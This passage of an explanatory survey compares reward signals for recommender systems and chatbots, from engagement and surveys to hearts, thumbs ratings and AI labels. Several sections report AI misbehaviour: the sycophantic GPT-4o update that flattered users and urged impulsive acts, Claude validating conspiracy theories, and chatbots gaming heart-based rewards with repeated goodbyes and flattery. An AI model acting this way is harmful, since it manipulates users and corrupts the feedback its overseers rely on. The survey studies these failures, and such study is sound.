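| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but one person gains nothing and the other gains 10. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform makes its content increasingly moreish, engagement rises until the person's net benefit reaches zero, and then the person suddenly quits. This could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media delete their accounts.

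Maximising engagement can also harm people who have no trouble stopping. A long series of instructional videos may hold their interest until they have learned what they need, when a shorter series might have taught them the same thing in less time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for people than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds their interest longer while giving them less value per item.

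When neither problem is serious, engagement is a good guide. If no content has a moreishness above $\alpha$, and the value of all content lies within $\beta$ of some $v_0$, then choosing the most engaging content costs people at most

$$2\beta\,T_S+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T_S$ is the number of items they would watch if the platform chose the best content for them. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, $v_0=2$ and $T_S=5$, the loss is at most 0.61, compared with a net benefit of about 5.

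Platforms cannot observe $p$ or $\bar v$, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a few surveys could reveal whether satisfaction rises or falls as engagement rises. If it falls, the platform should rely less on engagement, and if it rises, the platform can keep using its much larger supply of behavioural data. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the fourth row of the table, they meant to watch 5 items but watched 10.

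The model is deliberately simple. For example, it assumes that the content doesn't change during a session and that people correctly predict how much they will enjoy a visit on average. It also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. This last assumption is normative, because behaviour alone can't prove it.

### What people say about the posts they get

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. In early 2023, the ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or look at it for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users that February and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. They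 also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said of each whether they wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. This difference between ratings and time spent fits the idea of moreish content, and so does the kind of tweet the algorithm favoured. Its political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its tweets in general expressed more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

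Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the ten tweets that the user rated highest. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make feeds more one-sided, although the effect might be different on a real platform, which could choose from far more than the 20 or so tweets in this experiment. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without making the lists more one-sided.

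The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only a few weeks of one platform's ranking. It also measured how people judged single tweets, which may not reflect how they feel about an evening of scrolling.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they normally would. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided 10 coins among them according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they didn't engage with those sources more.

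The study can't show how common this gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people explain the gap, so they excluded the four people who didn't show one, and the final sample had only 20 people. They also defined the gap loosely, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and later gave posts of that kind at most one coin. The average was 1.25 coins per post, so even someone who spread their coins as evenly as possible would give one coin to six of the eight posts and could count as having a gap.

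In interviews, the 20 participants each arranged a feed for an invented person, such as an 18-year-old with no settled political views. Most put trustworthy and varied sources at the top. Their feeds were less like a feed ranked by total engagement than random feeds were, but had a similar mix of political views to it. The lists in Milli and colleagues' study, by contrast, were one-sided. One likely reason for the difference is that people choose differently when they decide what someone else should read.

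### The case for trusting behaviour

That difference points to a weakness of stated preferences, which is that they can be aspirational. Someone may sincerely want to be a person who reads long science articles, and rate them highly in a survey, but never want to read one after work. A system that relied on those ratings would fill the feed with articles that the person skips. Clicks and viewing time at least reflect how the person chose to spend some of their time.

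People can also be careless when they state their preferences, since answering a survey at random has no consequences for them and many rush to finish. Milli and colleagues had to exclude people who failed attention checks, and could not rule out that the rest got tired while judging 20 tweets in a row. Most users of a real platform don't answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

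People can also fail to build the feed they intend. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted educational and trustworthy feeds, but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up with feeds much like the one ranked by engagement. Two others copied an engagement-based algorithm on purpose, and one of them saw social media as a source of fun rather than news. An algorithm that tries to protect users from their own clicks would annoy someone like that.

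These arguments justify using behaviour as evidence, but not treating every kind of behaviour as equally good evidence. Adding a film to a wishlist takes a moment's thought, while an autoplaying video accumulates viewing time if the viewer simply doesn't stop it. The meaning of a signal also depends on the device. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said in an interview, reported in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, that viewing time may matter more on a television, while likes and dislikes may be more informative on a phone, where they are easier to give.

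### How large platforms use surveys

Large platforms now combine ratings with behavioural data. YouTube bases its recommendations partly on satisfaction surveys, alongside signals such as likes, dislikes and "not interested" clicks, and says the surveys help it measure "satisfaction, not just watch time". It judges a video's performance by whether people choose to watch it, keep watching it and enjoy it. Only a small share of viewers answer surveys, so YouTube has trained a model to predict how the rest would respond.

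Survey answers are scarce, according to figures published by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of these questions get a response, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. If the ranking model were trained on all the data together, the clicks and viewing times would swamp the answers.

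Li and colleagues therefore trained a small, separate set of parameters within the ranking model only on the survey answers. A version of direct preference optimisation then shifts the main ranking towards videos that people said they were satisfied with. Both parts keep learning as new answers arrive. In tests on live users, the method improved the platform's measures of satisfaction, and Kuaishou now uses it.

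Even this survey has a selection problem. To make sure people have seen enough to judge, Kuaishou asks only those who have watched for at least 7 seconds or reached the middle of the video. People who immediately swipe away a bad video never get the question, so the system must infer their dislike from their behaviour. Li and colleagues support the survey's validity by showing that satisfied users engage more than usual with the video, and dissatisfied users less. This agreement is reassuring, but the survey is useful only if its answers sometimes differ from what behaviour would predict.

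Meta describes a similar system for short videos in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Meta asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and weights the answers to correct for differences between the people who respond and those who don't. A small model then learns to predict the answers, using the main ranking model's predictions of clicks and other behaviour as inputs. These inputs let it estimate answers for people who weren't surveyed and videos that weren't rated.

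The new model worked better than the rule Meta had used to guess people's interests. Of the videos that the old rule identified as a good match, 48.3% were a good match according to the survey, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also found 66.1% of the good matches, while the old rule found 45.4%. These figures show that the old rule was poor, but they don't measure how well a ranking based purely on engagement would have done.

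In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests that Facebook could still make its videos more engaging by making them better. But the survey is about interests, and someone can find a video interesting and still regret the hour they spent on the app. Meta also gives videos with high predicted interest only a modest boost. Because satisfaction and engagement rose together, the test doesn't show which one Meta would choose if they conflicted.

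## Can chatbot users' reactions replace annotators' judgments?

Chatbots, like recommender systems, collect far more reactions from users than developers could buy from annotators. Users also judge answers to their own questions, while annotators follow guidelines that developers wrote. Some reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart under an answer. Others are implicit, such as copying an answer or rephrasing a request.

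A thumbs-up is a direct label, because the user deliberately judges one answer. But users react only when they feel like it, and a missing thumbs-up isn't a judgment. Traces of use are harder still to interpret:

| Signal | What it might measure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was helpful | The user is being polite before leaving |
| Heart | The answer moved or pleased the user | The chatbot has a warm tone |
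| Thumbs-down | The answer was wrong or unhelpful | The chatbot rightly refused a request |
| Copying | The text was useful | The user wants to show someone a mistake |
| Continuing to chat | The conversation was engaging | The answer left the problem unsolved |
| Rephrasing a request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |

### Hearts as a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model on the hearts that users gave to answers from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to long-term satisfaction, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. If the share of answers a user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher.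 The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of answers, so Han and colleagues built a training set of a million answers, 10% of which had hearts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict from the conversation whether an answer had received a heart. They treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like an answer don't press anything.

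The reward model predicted hearts well. About 85% of the time, it scored an answer with a heart higher than one without. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests, but none of those versions had been trained to raise this score.

Users also see only one answer at a time, so the reward model never learns from two answers to the same prompt. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, deleted one answer from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. The reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 3%. Like the KTO experiments, this tests the training method, not how well users judge answers.

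In their main experiment, Han and colleagues used hearts alongside annotators' judgments, not in place of them. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both learned from annotators' comparisons, and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| | No hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
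|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts at the higher weight is far larger than chance would produce. The 9.7% rise at the lower weight is less certain, with an error range of 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

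Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but a reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. The gap in reward is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

The answers also became more cheerful, though not longer, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get a heart because satisfied users often gave hearts as they were leaving, not because the farewell had pleased them. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

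The reward model trained on heart reactions could hardly distinguish factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was useful mainly for tone. It also penalised some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Users' reactions should be most useful when the goal is engagement itself. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models to predict hearts, thumbs ratings, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation ranked versions of the chatbot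 in much the same order as a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons did. But they found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, because the chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

Feedback often comes late. If a chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, users tend to give the thumbs-up to the answer and leave the question unrated. A reward model trained on these ratings then scores long, concrete answers above clarifying questions, even where a question would have led to a better answer.

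Nie and colleagues also describe an ending bias. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot's messages are full of thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learns to favour flattery.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of reactions are positive in one use and 50% in another, and both are equally common. A reward model can then predict 70% of reactions correctly just by recognising the use, without learning what makes an answer good.

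Earlier turns also influence users' reactions. A user who is already pleased or annoyed is likely to react the same way to the next answer, whatever its quality. The reward model can therefore learn to detect the mood of the conversation and give too little weight to the latest answer.

Nie and colleagues report no measurements of these biases, but Han and colleagues' results fit two of them. An ending bias would produce the extra goodbyes, and delayed feedback would produce the missing follow-up questions.

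Nie and colleagues kept the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing as extra scores in rejection sampling, where the chatbot generates several answers to a prompt, reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The main score comes from annotators' comparisons, so an answer that only flatters the user is less likely to be chosen. Rejection sampling isn't safe by itself, though. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four answers, but for one set of prompts they chose the best by the hearts score alone, and their model learned to say goodbye.

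Meta used annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and seven of the eight chatbot versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in live tests. The largest gain in engagement per active user was 19.4%. Annotators' judgments were therefore the better training signal, even for a product that Meta wanted people to use more.

Annotators' judgments give developers more control than users' reactions do. Nie and colleagues could discard pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour these features. They couldn't filter users' thumbs ratings this way, because each user sees only one answer. But a reward based on annotators' judgments can also become unreliable when a chatbot is optimised for it. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, yet engagement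 per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings-based reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

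An invented example shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward is added with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer totals 1.04 and the flattering answer 0.98. Raising the weight to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, at 1.16 to 1.08, even though the thumbs data haven't changed.

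OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in live tests seemed to like it. The live tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

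By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to block releases over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

OpenAI continued to use user feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future. In August 2025, it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, though some may return because they enjoy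 the flattery.

OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the thumbs reward from the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy it caused. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it shows a limit of direct labels. A thumbs-up probably reflects the user's sincere opinion of the answer at that moment, but the user may not find out until later whether the advice was good.

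*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives extreme examples from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2025. In about 0.048% of them, users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Some thanked Claude, and most continued to believe what it had told them. In another 0.018%, users acted on Claude's suggestions and regretted it, for example after sending a former partner a message Claude had drafted. If a user had given a thumbs-up before sending the message, the conversation would have counted as a success despite the later regret.

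### Feedback in conversation logs

Users also react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users mostly came to test chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out and correcting an error, and asking for missing information. More than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

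Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. The results also depend on how positive and negative feedback are defined. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a different language model, which classified 82% of follow-up messages in WildChat as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. They later counted some related follow-up questions as positive because these suggest interest. Liu and colleagues counted requests for missing information as negative. A message such as "Which sources support this?" could therefore raise an answer's reward in one dataset and lower it in the other.

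Praise can be misleading even when its meaning is clear. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused, or encouraged it to continue with a harmful task.

Because of this, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts from the logs, then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. In one version, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint to address. For comparison, they used KTO to train directly on praise and complaints, without new answers. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench contains 80 short questions, and WildBench contains longer, more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

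| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

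Mistral improved mostly by imitating a stronger model, since training on new answers to random prompts was enough to produce most of the gain. Using the content of the complaints raised scores further on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but can distract it from detailed instructions.

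Peng and colleagues got better results by using the feedback to train a reward model. They sorted follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones, and trained on the remaining 186,000 examples. Their larger, 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.8 to 95.1 for eight conventional reward models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects errors despite an attractive style, it scored 69.7, while none of the eight scored above 62.8. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the conventional reward models started from older language models. A cleaner comparison showed that, with the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, an advantage that a small team of annotators cannot match.

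The feedback still needed correction because users often complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request. When Peng and colleagues left these complaints in the data, their smaller reward model scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer only 28.5% of the time. Correcting 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, raised this to 90.4%, but it also made the model favour refusals too much, and its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The researchers used a language model to judge which complaints were unjustified, so on this point the reward reflects an AI system's judgment rather than the users'.

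### When silence isn't dissatisfaction

Copying and similar actions supply positive examples but no certain negative ones, because a satisfied user may read an answer and leave. The chance of a reaction also depends on the task. People often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM to correct for both problems.

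Let $y$ be the chance that an answer satisfies the user, and $t$ the chance that the user copies it if satisfied. If people copy only satisfying answers, the chance of a copy is $yt$, and the chance that an uncopied answer was satisfying is

$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}.$$

Suppose the two kinds of answer have the following values:

| | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying ($y$) | 60% | 80% |
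| Copied if satisfying ($t$) | 50% | 5% |
| Copied overall ($yt$) | 30% | 4% |
| Satisfying among the uncopied | 43% | 79% |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would give factual answers a reward of 0.30 and casual replies 0.04, although users are happier with the casual replies. ImplicitRM counts each uncopied casual reply as 79% of a success and 21% of a failure. Training with such proportions recovers the true satisfaction rates of 60% for factual answers and 80% for casual replies.

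In practice, nobody knows $y$ or $t$. ImplicitRM trains two networks, one to estimate $y$ and one to estimate $t$, from the text of the prompt and answer. It uses the current estimates to calculate the proportions, updates both networks to fit them, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the proportions are correct, but data on copying alone can't guarantee that. A copying rate of 4% fits $y=80\%$ and $t=5\%$ as well as it fits $y=5\%$ and $t=80\%$, and the formulas treat the two networks interchangeably. Propensity weighting in recommender systems has a similar problem, which developers can solve by showing items in random positions. A chatbot developer can't do this and would need other evidence, such as a survey that asks randomly chosen users whether an answer satisfied them.

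Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels. They treated answers with good labels as satisfying, hid some of these labels to imitate silent users, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model could explain. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a reward model that treated silence as dissatisfaction. The best existing method for each dataset reached 28%, 48% and 75%. Older methods that also allow for satisfied but silent users therefore achieve most of the improvement.

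The simulation was easier than real use in two ways. As Wang and colleagues describe it, every satisfying answer in a dataset was equally likely to get a reaction, so the test left out the difference between factual answers and casual replies that motivates the method. Reactions were also more common. Even in the hardest condition, 10% of satisfying answers got one, whereas Meta AI's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of all answers.

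Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models to be safer. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 92.6% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% when silence counted as dissatisfaction. But the simulated users approved only of the safer answers, while some real users praise harmful answers and complain about justified refusals. If users approve of the wrong answers, correcting for silence only measures their approval more accurately.

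## What does each source cost, and how does the cost grow?

The cost of a reward depends on how long one judgment takes, how many judgments training needs, and how much skill they require. Roughly,

$$C=F+n\,t\,w,$$

where $F$ is the cost of setting up the source, $n$ the number of judgments, $t$ the time per judgment, and $w$ the hourly wage of someone able to make it. For an automatic outcome check, nearly all the cost is in $F$. For expert demonstrations, $t$ and $w$ are both large. Clicks and hearts cost almost nothing by this formula, but it leaves out the work of correcting them.

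### How long one judgment takes

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people judging paintings took 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per rating. The difference is larger than Shah and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, where a comparison took about as long as a score. But comparing saves less time when performance is held equal. Five ratings of each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours, while the ten comparisons per painting that performed comparably would take about 30.

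Chatbot conversations take longer to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people spent just under a minute on each judgment of helpfulness or harmlessness, and explaining their reasoning aloud took about five minutes more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between 10 and 70 cents.

Annotators spend much of their time reading or watching the material, so asking several questions about the same material takes less time per label. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) had annotators compare two robot videos on several criteria at once, which took less time per label than asking for one preference per pair of videos.

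### What 100 hours can buy

Suppose a developer has 100 annotator-hours and wants to learn which of 200 chatbot answers are better. Rating an answer takes 1 minute, comparing two takes 1.5 minutes, and writing a new one as a demonstration takes 15 minutes.

| | Number in 100 hours | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6,000 | 30 ratings of each answer |
| Comparisons | 4,000 | 40 comparisons involving each answer |
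| Demonstrations | 400 | 400 new answers, but no judgments of the original 200 |

In Shah and colleagues' model, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$ in ratings and $\sigma_o$ in comparisons. Averaging 30 ratings leaves a typical error of $\sigma_c/\sqrt{30}$, or $0.18\,\sigma_c$. If the answers are close in quality, each comparison provides about $0.64/\sigma_o^2$ units of information, so 40 comparisons leave a typical error of about $0.20\,\sigma_o$. Comparisons are therefore more accurate if $\sigma_o$ is less than $0.92\,\sigma_c$. If a comparison took only 1 minute, the limit would be $1.13\,\sigma_c$. Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest only that $\sigma_o$ is typically below $1.41\,\sigma_c$, so either format could be more accurate.

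The demonstrations show only good answers, so the bad examples used in training have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's own answers. Writing demonstrations may also take more skill. If only specialists paid five times the wage can write them, the same money buys 80 demonstrations instead of 400.

A developer can also split the budget between labels and preferences. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where two AI models each guess a label. For a cost of 1, a person gives a preference by saying which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher cost $\rho$, the person supplies the true label, which also shows which guess was closer. With $\rho=5$ and a budget of 1,000, the developer could buy 200 true labels, or 100 true labels and 500 preferences.

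Dong and colleagues prove that some true labels are always necessary. If the guesses are 6 and 8 and the truth is 3, a preference for 6 doesn't show that both guesses are too high. Preferences are worth adding only if their information justifies their cost. In a test on the politeness of online requests, the method that automatically chose the split between labels and preferences gave more precise estimates than simpler strategies. But the researchers computed the preferences from human scores, so the test left out the mistakes people make when they compare. They also estimated a statistic about the data rather than training a policy.

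### Why nobody has to compare every pair

$N$ outcomes form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the 200 answers form 19,900. Comparing every pair is impractical for larger collections. In Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a simulated robot's stored experience can reach 100,000 images, which form about 5 billion pairs.

Far fewer comparisons are enough, because reward gaps add up. If A is 1 point above B and B is 2 points above C, then A is 3 points above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. A chain of $N-1$ pairs can therefore link all $N$ outcomes. But if the outcomes fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, the gap between the groups remains unknown, because adding 10 to every reward in one group changes no predictions.

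Errors accumulate along a single chain. If each gap in a chain of 200 answers has an independent error of 0.2, the gap between the two ends has an error of 2.8. Comparing random pairs creates shorter paths between answers. It takes roughly $\tfrac12N\ln N$ random pairs to connect all $N$ answers, or about 530 pairs for 200 answers. After that, precision depends mainly on how many comparisons involve each answer, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$.

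Annotators can also pick the best of several outcomes. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends large sets when human labels are scarce, because each choice then carries more information, and small sets when labels are cheap and generating the outcomes is the main expense. Its estimate that finding the best of $N$ takes at most $\log_2N$ comparisons is too low, because a knockout tournament among eight outcomes has three rounds but seven comparisons.

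*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to save time by letting people judge many outcomes at once. A program places similar situations close together on a map, and the person circles clusters and ranks them. Ranking 5 clusters of 20 situations each produces 4,000 comparisons, although many are redundant. In simulation, this method matched the best result from single comparisons in 1,330 seconds instead of 3,345 on a reaching task, and in 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489 on a task where a running robot had to stand on its head. Better labels don't explain the speedup, because the simulated cluster rankings contained errors and the single comparisons did not. But the result assumes that people can read the map, and the researchers tested the method with a real person on only two tasks.

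### Paying before or paying afterwards

An automatic check is expensive to build but cheap to run. Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours at $100 an hour writing tests for a programming task, and a reviewer would charge $5 per solution. The tests cost $800, the same as reviewing 160 solutions, which is only 20 groups of eight in GRPO training. But each new task needs its own tests, and developers have to repair a check when a model learns to exploit it. Answer keys can be expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of building GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, at about $100,000.

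Clicks are cheap to collect, but correcting them takes surveys or experiments that show results in random positions, and may achieve little. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, trained search-ranking models on raw clicks and on clicks corrected by each of five methods. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant of the top ten documents come first. On public data from the Chinese search engine Sogou, the model trained on raw clicks scored 0.867. A standard correction for position gave 0.866, and the best correction, which also tries to separate a document's position from its relevance, gave 0.868.

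### AI models as labellers

Using an AI model as the labeller greatly reduces the cost per judgment. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at annotating text. In 2024, other researchers found that language models could accurately predict searchers' preferences, but could also be manipulated into labelling irrelevant documents as relevant.

Human labelling was too slow to cover the full dataset in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, and at that rate, ten million would take about 77 years. People therefore verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. The paper still attributes most of the improvement to the small part that people had checked.

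Yu and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace clicks altogether. They used about 260,000 queries each from the Chinese search engines Sogou and Baidu. The language model Qwen2.5-32B labelled about 2.6 million query-document pairs. People would need over 43,000 hours to label them at one minute per pair.

The model labelled search results in four ways. It graded one document at a time from 0 to 4, graded all the results for a query together, ranked them, or selected the relevant ones. Grading documents one at a time took 52 hours on eight GPUs, while grading them together took 7.6 hours. At the quoted price of $0.80 per GPU-hour, the two methods cost $333 and $49. The grades given together also agreed best with human grades and produced the best ranking model.

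The table compares the best click-trained model with the best model trained on AI labels, and with a model trained on both.

| nDCG@10 | All queries | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou, clicks | 0.868 | 0.947 | 0.859 | 0.847 |
| Sogou, AI labels | 0.882 | 0.945 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Sogou, both | 0.890 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.865 |
| Baidu, clicks | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
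| Baidu, AI labels | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.621 |
| Baidu, both | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.659 | 0.620 |

AI labels did better overall, but clicks did slightly better on frequent queries. This advantage was much larger for the first result alone, where clicks scored 0.92 on Sogou's frequent queries and AI labels scored 0.83. Yu and colleagues attribute this to search engines already finding plenty of relevant pages for common queries, so the best page depends on quality and authority. Users' clicks reflect these qualities, but a language model that sees only the text can miss them. Giving the model a numerical authority score didn't help. Rare queries get few clicks, and how well a page's text matches the query's meaning matters more for them.

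The two sources also fail differently on irrelevant pages. Users mostly see results that a search engine has already judged relevant, so clicks provide few examples of truly irrelevant ones. When Yu and colleagues added such pages to the test, the click-trained model's performance fell further. Adding irrelevant pages to the training data helped that model but harmed the one trained on AI labels. The label-trained model could already recognise irrelevant pages, and after the addition it focused less on finer differences. However, the team had manually verified only ten irrelevant documents for the test.

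Combining clicks and AI labels gave the best overall scores. The method was designed to weight the two sources according to each query's frequency, but the weight on AI labels stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 throughout. The gain therefore came from using both sources rather than from adjusting their weights for each query.

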